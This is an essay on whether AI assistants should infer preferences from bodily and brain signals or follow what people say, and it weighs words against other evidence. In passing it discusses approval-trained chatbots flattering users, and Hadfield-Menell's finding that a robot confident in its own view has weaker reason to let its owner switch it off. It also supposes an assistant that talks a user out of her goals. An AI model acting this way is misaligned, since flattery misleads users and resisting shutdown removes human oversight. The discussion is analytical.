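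Eayrs, Tobing and colleagues (2025) write in *Reward and Efficacy Modulate the Rate of Anticipatory Pupil Dilation* that pupil size is a well-established marker of mental effort, but that results are less consistent when people are only preparing for a task. *Pupil dilation reflects effortful action invigoration in overcoming aversive Pavlovian biases* (2024) found that people's pupils widened much more when they responded than when they held back. So if the woman's pupils widen as she taps on a video, the tap may be part of the reason.

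The same bodily change can accompany opposite states of mind. In *Pupil dilation as a physiological marker of metacognitive processes* (Lenzoni, Horngacher and colleagues, 2026), 60 young adults answered questions about shapes and rated their confidence. Their pupils were wider when they gave high ratings. The researchers had expected the opposite, because an earlier study had found wider pupils before less confident answers.

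Skin conductance is no easier to interpret. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reports that it can rise, fall or stay the same when people are angry, and that it also rises in other emotions. The paper cites statistical summaries of hundreds of experiments, which found no set of bodily changes that reliably identifies one emotion. The differences may come from the situation rather than chance, so a wristband might identify emotions better if it learned one person's reactions in one setting.

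### Faces

Software that reads faces usually detects movements first, such as raised cheeks or a lowered brow, and then infers an emotion from them. A company may further infer that someone who looks happy wants more of what she is watching.

The first step, detecting facial movements, was already fairly accurate in 2017. The best programs agreed with human experts more than 90 percent of the time on well-lit, posed faces, though less often on everyday photographs. The second step, inferring emotion from those movements, is the main problem, and better cameras won't solve it. Barrett and colleagues draw on an analysis of 76 studies, with 4,487 people in total, that tested whether people made the expected face during an emotion, such as a scowl in anger. On average they did so only 22 percent of the time, ranging from 11 to 35 percent depending on the emotion. The strength of the expression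 correlated with measures of the emotion at 0.31 on average.

Most studies didn't report how often people made the same face without feeling the emotion, and that rate greatly affects how reliable a sign the face is. Suppose the woman enjoys half the moments of her evening and smiles in 22 percent of those moments. If she also smiles in 5 percent of the other moments, there is an 81 percent chance that she is enjoying herself when she smiles. If she smiles in 15 percent of the other moments, the chance is 59 percent. In both cases, the lack of a smile is weak evidence, because she is still enjoying herself in 45 to 48 percent of the moments when she isn't smiling.

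People often smile for an audience. In one study, only 25 of 119 judo fighters who had just won a match smiled in the way that wrinkles the eyes, which many psychologists have considered a sign of real happiness. Whether a winner was interacting with the audience predicted this smile better than how happy he said he was. The woman watches alone, so she may enjoy a video without moving her face.

Trained actors don't express each emotion in one fixed way either. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* (2021) examined how actors posed for detailed scenarios involving 13 emotions. Their poses were moderately consistent only for fear, happiness and surprise.

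Barrett and colleagues conclude that the meaning of a facial expression depends heavily on context, not that faces are meaningless. Software might learn subtler patterns than a smile or scowl. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* (2024) used neural networks to analyse 45,231 videos of people's reactions and found 12 dimensions of facial expression that distinguished emotional experiences. This is evidence that faces carry information about feelings, but a link across thousands of videos may be too weak to show what one person feels at one moment.

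### Electrodes and scanners

Electroencephalography, or EEG, uses electrodes on the scalp to record electrical activity in the brain. It shows changes within milliseconds but is poor at showing where they come from. Market researchers often use a measure called frontal alpha asymmetry, which compares the strength of one brain rhythm on the two sides of the forehead:

asymmetry = ln(alpha power on the right) − ln(alpha power on the left)

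Alpha power tends to be lower where the brain is more active. If it is 6 on the right and 4 on the left, the score is about 0.41, and researchers infer relatively more activity on the left, which many associate with an urge to approach something. A review cited in *Frontal alpha asymmetry and instructed satisfaction-rating changes after price presentation* (2026) found that, of the brain-rhythm measures, this one was the most consistently associated with people's stated preferences. But people can approach something without liking it. Angry people, for example, may approach whatever has annoyed them, and psychologists have linked anger to the same asymmetry.

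Other researchers train a program to find useful patterns on its own. *Multimodal consumer choice prediction using EEG signals and eye tracking* (2025) combined EEG with eye movements to predict whether people would buy products, and reported high accuracy. The data had fewer examples of buying than of not buying, so the researchers added artificial examples to balance it. Accuracy can be misleading when one outcome is much more common than the other. If people buy only one product in five, a program that always predicts "no" is right 80 percent of the time. The researchers say they still need to test the method on larger and more varied groups.

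Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen that follow brain activity by a few seconds. It locates activity much more precisely than EEG, but the person has to lie still in a scanner. Researchers often pick a brain region in advance and test whether the average signal there predicts what people choose.

### Forecasting what a crowd will do

Some of the best-known evidence that brain scans can add to self-reports comes from anti-smoking advertisements. Falk, Berkman and Lieberman (2012), in *From Neural Responses to Population Behavior*, scanned smokers while they watched three television campaigns for a telephone helpline. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Small “Neural Focus Groups” Predict Anti-Smoking Ad Campaign Success*, the 31 participants were heavy smokers who wanted to quit. The researchers compared the smokers' opinions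 and brain activity with the number of calls after each campaign.

| Measure | Campaigns, from best to worst |
|---|---|
| Smokers' opinions | B, A, C |
| Activity in the medial prefrontal cortex | C, B, A |
| Increase in calls to the helpline | C, B, A |

The smokers correctly ranked B above A but wrongly put C last, because they found it annoying. A random ranking of the three campaigns would be right one time in six. Falk and colleagues reported further support in a supplement. When they ranked the campaigns by each smoker's brain activity, the correct order was the most common, but it was not when they used other brain regions for comparison. However, each campaign ran in a different area, so some of the difference in calls may have come from the areas rather than the advertisements.

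The smokers were also judging which campaign would work best. They may have predicted other people's behaviour poorly without being wrong about what they themselves wanted. All of them said they wanted to quit, and nothing in their scans contradicted that.

In a follow-up, *Functional Brain Imaging Predicts Public Health Campaign Success*, researchers scanned 50 smokers and predicted responses to an email campaign of 400,000 messages. Brain activity and self-reports together explained up to 65 percent of the variation in how well the messages worked. The brain data helped predict responses to strong arguments against smoking, but not to neutral images.

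In *Neuroforecasting reveals generalizable components of choice*, Genevsky, Tong and Knutson (2025) used brain scans from two earlier experiments to forecast the choices of much larger groups online. In one experiment, people decided whether to give money to film projects on a crowdfunding site, and in the other, which videos to watch.

| | Film projects | Videos |
|---|---|---|
| People whose scans the researchers analysed | 32 | 33 |
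| People choosing online | 2,956 | 992 |
| Variation in online choices explained by the scanned people's choices | 10% | 0.5% |
| Variation explained by their brain activity | 25% | 22% |

Activity in the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in motivating people to seek rewards, predicted what the crowd chose. Activity in the medial prefrontal cortex predicted only what the scanned people chose. This is hard to reconcile with the smoking study, where the successful forecast came from activity in the medial prefrontal cortex. Genevsky and colleagues suggest that different brain regions may matter for different kinds of decision.

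The comparison may also make people's choices look less useful than they are. The scanned people could give real money to a project, while people online only said which of two projects they preferred. In the quarter of the online group most similar to the scanned people, the scanned people's choices of film projects explained 19 percent of the variation, almost as much as their brain activity did (21 percent). Their choices of videos still explained almost nothing.

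These forecasts are much less useful to a personal assistant than to an advertiser, because the assistant needs to know what is particular to one person, which the advertiser can ignore. Genevsky and colleagues think activity in the nucleus accumbens predicts crowds' choices well because it reflects early reactions that many people share, while a person's final choice also depends on her own tastes and circumstances.

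The largest analysis, *Brain activity explains message effectiveness* (Scholz, Chan and colleagues, 2025), pooled 16 sets of brain scans from 572 people who saw 739 messages. The scans added a modest amount of information about the messages' success with the public that the people's own reports had not provided. In an interview for Dolan's *Neuroimaging data reveals a “common currency” for effective communication* (2026), the researchers put the effect at 0.22 standard deviations and said that a brain scanner "is not a 'mind-reading' tool". If two groups of messages differed by 0.22 standard deviations, a typical message in the better group would beat about 59 percent of those in the other.

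### Learning from unspoken reactions

A machine could also learn from people's reactions while it works, without stopping to ask for their judgment. In 2020 Yuchen Cui and colleagues filmed people watching a computer-controlled taxi that picked up passengers and ran into obstacles. The viewers earned more money when the taxi did well. A neural network learned to estimate from their faces which events were good or bad, and the researchers then tried it on a robot doing a different task.

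EEG can provide a similar signal, because the brain responds in a characteristic way to mistakes. Lenzoni and colleagues describe an early negative change in voltage, which researchers associate with unconscious processing of an error, and a later positive one, which they associate with noticing it. Similar changes occur when people watch a machine make a mistake. A program can learn to estimate p, the probability that the person has just seen an error, and subtract it from the machine's reward:

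reward = task reward − λp

Here λ sets how much the person's reaction counts. If λ is 1, an action that earns 0.5 for the task but produces an error signal with a probability of 0.7 has a reward of −0.2, so training makes it less likely. In 2025 Suzie Kim and colleagues used error signals in a similar way to train a simulated robot arm to move objects around obstacles. It performed about as well as arms trained with detailed rewards designed by hand.

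This works best when everyone agrees on what counts as a mistake, such as a robot knocking over a cup. But if the assistant suggests a novel when the woman expects a video, her brain may respond as if to an error because the suggestion is unexpected, even if she is glad of it a minute later.

### Checking signals against self-reports

Researchers building a system to detect enjoyment usually need examples of people enjoying themselves, and they usually identify these by asking. *In-scanner thoughts contribute to resting-state functional connectivity* (2026) illustrates this reliance on self-report. Researchers used 469 brain scans to predict what people said about their thoughts in the scanner, and counted a prediction as successful if it matched the self-report. The scans predicted how awake people said they had been and two broad patterns of thought. They predicted the answers to three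 of 11 specific questions, but one of those results disappeared after the researchers corrected for running many tests.

A system trained like this can't easily show that the reports are wrong. If the woman says she enjoyed a video and the system predicts that she didn't, its designers will count the disagreement as the system's error. If she always exaggerates her enjoyment by a point, the system will learn to predict a point too high. It could correct careless slips, but not a consistent bias.

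Researchers can partly avoid this dependence by training on something other than self-reports. Cui and colleagues knew which events earned their viewers money, and Falk and colleagues had the helpline's call records. But call records show what people did, so a signal that predicts calls has the same limits as other evidence from behaviour.

Even a signal whose errors have nothing to do with hers may not be strong enough to overrule her. Suppose her statements about what she enjoys are right 90 percent of the time. She says she enjoys a novel, but a signal with the error rates from the first example fails to appear. The chance that she enjoys it falls to

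(0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.7) = 0.72

The assistant might reasonably ask her again, but it should still think she is probably right.

A more basic objection is that most of these signals show arousal or the pull of a reward, and neither is the same as enjoyment or approval. If the woman's nucleus accumbens responds strongly when she sees her phone, that may confirm the phone attracts her, which her viewing history already suggests. It can't show whether she approves of the attraction or has resolved to resist it. The signals could be more useful for choosing when to ask her what she wants. If her face and pulse suggest she lost interest ten minutes ago, the assistant could ask whether she wants to stop.

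### Answering by brain activity

Some patients with severe brain injuries don't respond to anything at the bedside but can still follow instructions in their heads, so brain activity is their only means of answering. Bodien, Allanson and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness*, studied 353 patients at six centres. They gave the patients instructions, such as to imagine playing tennis, and looked for the matching brain activity with fMRI, EEG or both. Of the 241 patients who had not visibly followed any commands, 60 (25 percent) showed the matching brain activity on at least one of these tests.

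A negative result means much less. Of the 112 patients who did respond to commands at the bedside, more than 60 percent failed the brain tests. These tests require sustained attention and memory, and even some healthy volunteers fail them. *Disorders of Consciousness, Language and Communication Following Severe Brain Injury* (2025) adds that patients who have trouble understanding language are much less likely to show a response. The 25 percent figure may not apply to unresponsive patients in general, because Bodien and colleagues didn't choose their patients at random.

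Answering a question takes more than following a command. In 2010 Martin Monti and colleagues asked one patient to imagine playing tennis for one answer and walking around his home for the other. He correctly answered five of six questions about his life, such as whether his father had a certain name. The scan for the sixth showed almost no activity in the relevant areas. Someone guessing would get all five right only about 3 percent of the time. Other researchers use EEG and ask patients to count taps on one wrist for "yes" and on the other for "no".

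These answers work as speech because the patient decides which brain activity to produce and both sides have agreed what it means. Doctors don't have to guess whether activity in a reward region means the patient wants something. But such an answer is also a self-report, so the patient could misunderstand the question or be wrong about how he will feel next year.

Doctors can reduce decoding errors by repeating a question. If they decode each answer correctly 80 percent of the time, and the errors are independent, the majority of three answers is right about 90 percent of the time. For a decision about life support, they would also need to know that the patient understands the choice, which a few yes-or-no answers may not establish.

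Brain implants let some paralysed people say much more. In 2025 Erin Kunz and colleagues reported that they could decode sentences that people with implants had only imagined saying, with up to 74 percent accuracy. The implants could also pick up numbers when participants counted silently, with no intention of communicating. To prevent this, the researchers tested a system that starts decoding only after the user imagines a password.

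### Consent and the law

The woman can't stop her pupils from widening the way she can decline to answer a question. If she agrees once to a camera that suggests better videos, she may not expect it to infer that she is lonely or attracted to someone on the screen. The assistant would need her permission for each kind of inference, not just for the recording, and she should be able to switch the camera off without losing the rest of the service. Unresponsive patients can't give permission before a test finds a way to communicate with them, so Bodien and colleagues had to get consent from others on their behalf.

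Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act's preamble explains that such systems are unreliable, don't distinguish well between emotions and may not work across cultures and situations. Barrett and colleagues make much the same criticisms. The preamble also cites the imbalance of power, since an employee or student may not feel free to refuse.

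The ban doesn't cover an assistant that the woman uses at home. But the Act generally treats other emotion recognition systems as high-risk, and requires their operators to tell the people exposed to them. It defines these systems as ones that infer emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as faces and voices, which excludes a chatbot that guesses her mood only from what she types.

UNESCO's member states adopted a nonbinding recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025. It calls for explicit consent and protection of mental privacy, warns against using neural data to monitor employees' productivity, and advises against non-medical use by children. Colorado and California added neural data to their privacy laws in 2024.

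Accepting a company's terms may not be enough to let it keep a person's brain data, either. Guido Girardi, a former Chilean senator, bought an EEG headset from the American company Emotiv and accepted its terms. He later filed a complaint, and in 2023 Chile's Supreme Court ordered Emotiv to delete his brain data, even though the company said the data it kept was anonymous.

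## Does an AI that follows stated preferences serve only part of the person?

The woman has told her assistant that she wants to read. If it recommends a novel every night and ignores her viewing history, a critic might complain that it is serving only the part of her mind that talks. The argument runs:

1. One subsystem of a person's mind produces what she says.
2. That subsystem has limited access to the rest of her mind, and it shapes what she says for listeners.
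3. An AI guided by her words pursues what that subsystem says she wants.
4. So the AI serves that subsystem and not the whole person.

Hargadon (2026) argues in *Why Trying to "Align" AI to Human Values Is a Category Error* that RLHF teaches chatbots to match "the narrative layer of human cognition" and that they miss what actually drives people. In Hargadon's view, this happens because people tell respectable stories about their values and raters reward answers that sound polite and socially safe.

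### Does one subsystem do the talking?

Kurzban holds that no single system produces both a person's words and her actions. Some philosophers have reached a similar view by thinking about weakness of will. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Donald Davidson suggested in 1982 that we can best understand weakness of will by supposing that the mind contains partly independent subsystems.

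Everything a person does, including stating a preference, uses some mental processes and not others. But nobody concludes that a walk to the shops benefits only the processes that move the walker's legs. To show that an AI that follows stated preferences serves only part of the person, the argument needs the stronger claim that the processes behind speech have their own aims, which an AI could serve while harming the person as a whole.

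In *Conflicts Between Mental Subagents*, Alexander (2010) proposed that consciousness exists largely to make a good impression on others. Several readers doubted this. One, JanetK, replied that people have one mind and are aware of some of its activity. Another, Tim Tyler, compared consciousness to a business park where the public relations department has its headquarters but plenty of other work goes on. For example, someone concentrating on a book stops noticing background noise, which helps her read but doesn't improve anyone's impression of her.

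Alexander answered that the two views make different predictions. If conscious thought exists for reflection, people should give correct reasons for their decisions. If it exists for public relations, their reasons should be only loosely related to what they do. The study of rental homes by Morris and colleagues supports Tyler's view, since people's accounts of what mattered to them closely matched their choices. But people have little reason to hide what they want in a home, and they described their own generosity less accurately when they had fallen short of their standards.

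### From a part's words to a part's interests

So the claim about limited access and flattering speech is partly true. The next claim, that the AI pursues what the speaking subsystem wants, is less well supported, because people express much more than that subsystem's wishes when they speak. They talk about memories, plans and promises, and they can describe wants they don't like or understand, as in "I keep picking up my phone and I don't know why."

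In Hargadon's case, the words also come from raters rather than from the woman herself. A rater who has never met her may guide her poorly even if the rater's own mind is undivided.

Even if only part of a person produces a stated preference, an AI that follows it may still serve the whole person. When a patient asks for dialysis, only some of his mental processes produce the request, but the treatment keeps all of him alive. A critic who claims that the AI serves only the part that speaks would have to show that what people ask for benefits that part and neglects the rest.

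Sometimes it might. If the processes behind speech specialise in making the woman look good, an assistant could satisfy them by telling her that she is obviously a reader at heart. She might rate that answer highly without having a better evening. Hargadon predicts that chatbots trained on approval will flatter people in this way, and the argument is most convincing here.

### Wei Dai's two-part mind

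The argument would be stronger if the parts of a mind really wanted different things. In 2009 the computer engineer Wei Dai described an imaginary creature with such a mind in *A Master-Slave Model of Human Preferences*. Some people hoped to build an AI that would work out human preferences, make them consistent and act on them. Dai asked them what such an AI would do for this much simpler creature.

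The creature has a hidden part that wants health, sex, status and power. These aims never change. The hidden part can't act or speak, so it controls a conscious part that can, by giving it pleasure and pain and by changing what it values. The conscious part wants pleasure, freedom from pain and whatever else the hidden part has made it value, and it normally doesn't know the hidden part exists.

In Dai's example, the hidden part of a number theorist made him love mathematics because mathematics could bring him status. One day he finds it a waste of time and goes into politics and philanthropy, because the hidden part has found a better route to status and power. He was sincere when he said he loved mathematics for its own sake, and he is sincere about philanthropy now.

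The model accounts for some familiar facts about people. Someone may sincerely want power to help others, then lose interest in helping once he has it. Most people like pleasure but would refuse an electrode that stimulated their pleasure centres all day, since a person in that state would gain little status. One commenter doubted that status explains devotion to mathematics, because too few people gain status from it to account for the number of talented people who devote themselves to it. The commenter thought people more likely evolved a general tendency to become absorbed in whatever their society encourages.

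Dai saw three possible answers to the question of whose preferences an AI should follow. The table applies them to the number theorist while he still loves mathematics.

| Whose preferences count | What the AI might do | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole creature's | Help him gain status, by whatever route works | His love of mathematics is only a means to the hidden part's aims | Perhaps only conscious beings matter morally, and the hidden part may not be conscious |
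| The conscious part's | Help him prove theorems | This part is conscious and runs his daily life | If the AI had asked a year later, it would have got a different answer |
| A compromise between the two | Steer him towards mathematics that wins prizes | Both parts have aims | Dai wasn't sure why the parts should count as separate individuals |

An AI that follows the conscious part of a person could also preserve values the person would otherwise outgrow. One reader imagined a boy who values sweets and computer games and thinks girls are icky. An AI that protected those values from change would stop him from growing up. Another reader was glad to have outgrown such values, but said that for the child he had been, the change was "a disaster, tantamount to death".

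Dai says the model leaves out weakness of will, which is the woman's main problem. In the model, the conscious part controls every action, so the model can't explain why she picks up the phone while thinking she ought to read. Alexander's later version fits her better, because it gives the conscious part only some influence over behaviour. He argued that the conscious part must have some influence, since nobody would believe a person whose fine words never led to action.

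It is also doubtful that people contain anything like Dai's hidden part. A commenter called pjeby objected that neither part of a human mind is an agent in its own right, and compared the speaking part to a graphics chip that draws pictures for other people to look at. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, accepted that pleasure, pain and unnoticed influences steer people, but thought no coherent planner was behind them. He saw them as remnants of evolution that often make little sense outside the environment in which they evolved. If he is right, an AI that tried to serve the woman's hidden plan would find old habits and drives instead of a plan.

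### Alexander's case for the conscious side

Earlier in 2009, Scott Alexander defended the conscious mind in *Would Your Real Preferences Please Stand Up?*. He discusses a drunk who loses his wife and children and says he wishes he could stop. The economist Bryan Caplan suspects that such men often prefer drinking, and claim otherwise because people judge an unrepentant drunk more harshly. Alexander calls this the Cynic's Theory. He calls the alternative the Naive Theory, in which the man really wants to stop but an unconscious force controls what he does.

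Alexander thinks both theories describe the same facts. The man's conscious mind sincerely wants to stop drinking, something else keeps him drinking, and the theories differ only over which to call his real preference. As evidence of sincerity, Alexander says he has tried techniques against his own procrastination without telling anyone. He sides with the conscious mind because it can reason, think about morality and have experiences.

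Hanson objected that Alexander's evidence for this came from his conscious mind's opinion of itself. Alexander replied that everyone has to judge with the mind they have, and that the same objection would rule out his reasons for believing in evolution. That is a fair reply to a general doubt about reasoning, but a person's conscious mind has more at stake in whether its own wishes should win than in whether evolution happened.

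In 2011 Alexander suggested a way to tell an urge from a real preference. He compared a boy's wish to become an astronaut with his own desire for a cookie when he is on a diet.

| | The cookie | Becoming an astronaut |
|---|---|---|
| Would he press a button that gave it to him at once? | No, he has no urge to press a button that teleports a cookie into his stomach | Yes |
| Would he press a button that removed the desire? | Yes | No, because then he wouldn't become an astronaut |
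| Would he mind if something distracted him and he missed his chance? | No | Yes, he would be angry |

Alexander feels the urge to eat a cookie only when one is in front of him, so he concludes that no part of him is trying to bring about a world in which he eats more cookies. He compares the urge to a tornado, which destroys towns without aiming to.

Commenters raised cases that don't fit Alexander's model as well. One pointed out that someone who craves heroin invents new ways to get it, as people do with goals they are proud of, rather than just repeating what worked before. The same commenter agreed that the person might still press the button that removed the craving. Another hated procrastinating and read about ways to stop, but avoided trying them for fear that they would work, which looks like an effort to keep a want the commenter disowned. Alexander conceded that his model was too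 simple.

Another reply was that the parts of the mind we can't observe sometimes reflect our values better than our stated principles do. A person may adopt a neat ethical theory, then learn that it favours a vast population of people whose lives are barely worth living over a smaller, happy one. She has a gut feeling that something is wrong, and she revises the theory. If she had told an AI to follow the original theory, she would have regretted it.

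The button tests also can't show what a silent part of the mind wants, because the person answers by imagining the buttons and saying what he would do. They are better at showing which wants he stands by. If the woman says she would gladly press a button that stopped the phone from attracting her, the assistant learns that she disowns the attraction.

### Hanson's compromise

*Resolving Your Hypocrisy* compares the conscious mind to a company's public relations department. The department is much like Kurzban's press secretary, though it can sometimes change a decision by warning that the decision will look bad. Hanson advises people to accept that their motives are less noble than they would like. Yudkowsky replied that he might be wrong about what causes his actions, but his ideals are still the ones he chose, and he now has to enforce them.

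Hanson wants people to make peace between the conflicting parts of themselves and give up what he calls an internal civil war. He does not think that the unconscious is right and the conscious mind wrong. He said that a compromise in Dai's model would mean the conscious part held values closer to the hidden part's aims, so those values would need less adjusting. A number theorist who admitted that he liked recognition might choose a career he was less likely to abandon. His honesty would also have a disadvantage, because people may prefer to associate with someone who claims to love only the truth.

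Alexander doubts that anyone can bargain with an urge. If the woman allows herself videos on Tuesdays and Fridays, the phone won't attract her any less on Wednesdays. He accepts that it can be wise to give in a little to prevent a larger lapse, just as firefighters let small fires burn to prevent large ones, but he doesn't think fairness to the urge is a reason to do it.

But she may be able to bargain with herself as she is at other times. The psychiatrist George Ainslie argues that people overvalue whatever is about to happen, foresee this, and try to prevent it. If she expects one lapse to lead to others, she has more at stake tonight than one evening. On this view, the bargain is between the same woman on different days and doesn't require a second mind.

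Alexander and Hanson could therefore recommend the same two nights of videos for different reasons. They would be more likely to disagree if an AI could safely and permanently remove the phone's attraction. On Alexander's view she has no reason to keep it, but Hanson's view gives her reason to ask what she would lose. Dai asked Hanson a larger version of this question. If the conscious part could create a powerful AI and choose its values before the hidden part could react, would the conscious part have any duty to respect the hidden part's preferences? Hanson answered that neither part can function without the other, so a complete takeover would require redesigning the human mind, and he had no reliable opinion about that.

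### Does a part that cannot speak have interests?

Alexander's claim that his unconscious has no experiences is true only by definition, since he assigns anything he experiences to his conscious mind. Dai suggested that the hidden part may be conscious but unable to speak. Cases of people whose brain hemispheres were surgically separated make that hard to dismiss, since the right hemisphere of Gazzaniga's patient picked out a shovel for a reason he never gave aloud. Researchers still disagree about whether such a patient has one stream of awareness or two.

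A hen can suffer even though it can't speak, so being unable to speak doesn't show that something has no interests. But nobody has shown that the woman's attraction to her phone experiences anything, or that it is worse off when she reads. Complex behaviour doesn't settle the question. Alexander notes that unconscious processes pick out promising chess moves and handle most of his grammar, but he wouldn't feel obliged to respect the wishes of a laptop that ran similar programs.

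A reaction can still matter to the person who has it, even if it has no claims of its own. *You're allowed to be inconsistent*, by the AI researcher Nate Soares, describes someone who wants to help Alice with her homework but feels an unease she can't put into words. Soares recommends imagining a negotiation in which the uneasy side says what worries it and what would satisfy it. The would-be helper might realise that she had promised the evening to someone else. Similarly, a person who confidently announces a huge project and then can't start it may lack self-control, or her reluctance may reflect a better estimate of her chances than her announcement did.

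Software can now help with such conversations. *InnerPond* (2026) describes an AI system that gives several of a user's "selves" a voice. What the AI wrote for a self was in tension with how users already saw themselves, and a voice that agrees too easily loses its value as a separate perspective. Because a language model writes the words, users still have to judge whether a voice expresses something in them or is just plausible writing.

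### Every other signal comes from a part too

An AI can't serve the whole person by ignoring what she says. Clicks partly reflect impulse, as in the model by Kleinberg and colleagues. Activity in the nucleus accumbens mainly reflects how strongly a reward attracts her. Ratings of enjoyment leave out commitments, such as a promise she made to her sister. If following her stated preferences serves only part of her because only part of her produces them, the same is true of following any of these signals, so the argument gives no reason to prefer them to what she says.

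*Alignment as Neural Integration*, a 2026 essay, recommends making AI answerable to the limbic system, a group of brain regions involved in emotion and motivation. It cites the neurologist Antonio Damasio's patients with damage to an area that combines emotional signals with reasoning. They could still analyse their options but made disastrous decisions in ordinary life. This is a good reason to think people need feelings to decide well, but it doesn't follow that feelings should have the final say. A commenter objected that the system behind our desires might have only primitive goals, like the hidden part in Dai's model.

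*Constructive Alignment* (2026) warns that if developers combine a person's many layers of preference into one objective, they will favour whichever signals are easiest to observe or optimise. It proposes that AI systems keep the conflict between those layers low over time. One simple way to write the total is

total conflict = c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …

where each c is the conflict on one day and γ, which is at most 1, reduces the weight of later days. If each evening of unwanted videos counts as 1 and γ is 0.9, three in a row add up to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. The system would try to keep the total below an agreed limit.

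This takes more of her into account, but a low total conflict doesn't show which side should give way. The assistant could eliminate the conflict by persuading the woman to stop caring about books. *Constructive Alignment* suggests helping people align their everyday choices with their broader commitments, but that requires judging which of her preferences are the broader ones.

Words have an advantage over the other signals because a person can use them to describe the others. The woman can say that the phone attracts her, that she doesn't enjoy it much and that she wants help. Her viewing history might suggest the attraction, but it can't show what she has decided to do about it.

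### The version that survives

An AI that treats what someone says as a complete account of her interests will neglect those she hasn't noticed or doesn't like to mention. This claim is well supported, but the stronger claim, that an AI guided by speech serves a subsystem instead of the person, fails. The weaker claim doesn't require a person to have several minds, only the ordinary ignorance and bias that the experiments found. It applies most to subjects on which people want to look good.

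A more capable AI could make the neglect worse. People state ideals knowing that tiredness, appetite and second thoughts will limit how far they follow them. If the assistant locked the woman's phone at eight every evening because she had said she wanted to read, it would hold her to that goal more strictly than she ever had. The assistant might also change what she says she wants. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (2025) points out that a continuing relationship with an AI shapes the preferences the AI is supposed to serve, and raises the question of whether the AI should satisfy a user's immediate wishes or challenge them for her long-term benefit.

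The woman could also ask for her phone back on Friday. An assistant that follows only stated preferences would then have two conflicting ones and need some way to decide between them.

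## How should an AI weigh words against other evidence?

When the woman asks for her phone back on Friday, her assistant has two conflicting statements from her and a viewing history that suggests she prefers videos. A simple statistical way to combine this evidence is to treat each source as an imperfect measurement of one quantity, such as how much she wants to read rather than watch videos, and to give more weight to sources with smaller errors.

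### Averaging words and habits

Suppose the scale runs from −10 (she strongly wants videos) to +10 (she strongly wants to read). Her words suggest +6, with a standard deviation of 2, which is roughly the typical size of the error. Her viewing history suggests −2, with a standard deviation of 4. A source's precision is 1 divided by the square of its standard deviation, so her words have a precision of 1/4, or 0.25, and her history has a precision of 1/16, or 0.0625. The estimate is the average weighted by precision:

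(0.25 × 6 + 0.0625 × (−2)) / (0.25 + 0.0625) = 4.4

Her words count four times as much as her history because their typical error is half as large.

This assumes that neither source errs consistently in one direction. If the assistant knows that people in her position exaggerate by 3 points to impress the listener, it should lower her +6 to +3, which brings the estimate to 2.0. If 3 points is only the average and the amount varies widely from person to person, her words are also less precise evidence. If that variation has a standard deviation of 2, the estimate falls to about 1.3.

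Developers would struggle to find the right numbers. To measure how far people's statements are from what they want, developers would need another way to know what people want. They can compare statements with choices, but they can't tell from a mismatch which is wrong. The result depends heavily on these numbers. If a developer assumed that viewing histories were off by only 1 point, the estimate would be −0.4, and the assistant would recommend videos.

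Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, put this idea in a more general form. They treat everything a person does as a choice between options, including options that nobody lists. Someone who switches off a robot could have left it running, so the robot can infer that she preferred it to stop. In their model, the probability that a person picks an option is proportional to

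exp(β × value of the result)

where β measures how reliably she picks the better option. At zero she picks at random, and at very high values she almost never picks a worse one. Each kind of evidence has its own β, and the robot combines them by multiplying the probabilities.

Suppose the assistant considers only two possibilities, that reading is one point better for the woman than videos or one point worse, and starts with even odds. It sets β at 2 for what she says and 0.5 for what she does on one evening. When she says she would rather read, the odds that reading is better rise to about 7.4 to 1. Each evening of videos multiplies those odds by about 0.61. After one such evening, the assistant is 82 percent confident that reading is better, and after four it is back to even odds. After 26, it is almost certain that videos are better.

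That certainty depends on each piece of evidence being independent of the others once we know what the person wants, an assumption Jeon and colleagues state openly. If the same autoplay setting kept her watching every night, the assistant learns little more from 26 evenings than from one. Jeon and colleagues also warn that a robot with the wrong model of a person may infer a worse goal than a designer would have written by hand.

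### When there is no single quantity

An average of 4.4 makes sense only if both sources measure the same thing. The woman's +6 may describe what she thinks is a better evening, while the −2 describes how strongly the phone attracts her. Both could be exactly right, in which case 4.4 describes neither her judgement nor the attraction.

If both sources measured one quantity with the errors assumed above, they would differ by 8 points or more about 7 percent of the time, which is unusual but not very rare. If the gap stays as large when the assistant has better evidence from both sources, it should suspect that one source has an unknown bias, or that she wants different things in different senses of "want". Collecting more data of the same kind won't show which explanation is right.

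An AI shouldn't average commitments with other evidence either, because they are decisions rather than measurements of what someone wants. The woman's 26 evenings of videos are good evidence about whether she will keep her resolution to read after dinner, but not that she resolved to split her evenings between reading and videos.

### Evidence or veto

If an AI treats words only as evidence, they count for less as its other evidence improves. Suppose better sensors cut the assistant's error in inferring what the woman wants from her behaviour to half a point. Her words would then get about 6 percent of the weight, and the estimate would be −1.5 even though she had said +6. In 2017 Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found a similar problem with off switches. A robot that is unsure what its owner wants has a reason to let her switch it off, because her decision is evidence of what she wants.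 That reason weakens as the robot becomes more certain of its own view, or comes to think that she often makes mistakes.

A veto doesn't weaken in this way. If the woman can veto the assistant's reminders, the assistant stops sending them when she says so, however confident it is that they help her.

One reason to give a person's words a veto, even when they are poor evidence, is that people can argue about them. If the assistant says, "You told me you wanted to read," she can answer that she meant at weekends, or that she has changed her mind. She can't correct how her pupils dilated or withdraw last month's viewing history. She can only use words to object to what the assistant infers from them, so her words need some force beyond their value as evidence. A veto also protects her from errors that nobody has noticed, such as a developer choosing the wrong β.

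Critics can reply that a veto abandons people to their mistakes. A man might tell his assistant to stop reminding him about his blood pressure tablets because he never forgets them, when his pill dispenser shows that he misses three days a week. If the assistant obeys without telling him this, he may have a stroke because of a false belief it could have corrected.

The assistant can respect his veto and still tell him once what the dispenser shows and ask whether he would like a different kind of reminder. It can also refuse to help him double his dose, because a right to stop others from acting on his behalf doesn't include a right to their help. The critics still have a point about people who can't reconsider or can't undo a mistake. In an emergency, someone may need to act before there is time for a conversation.

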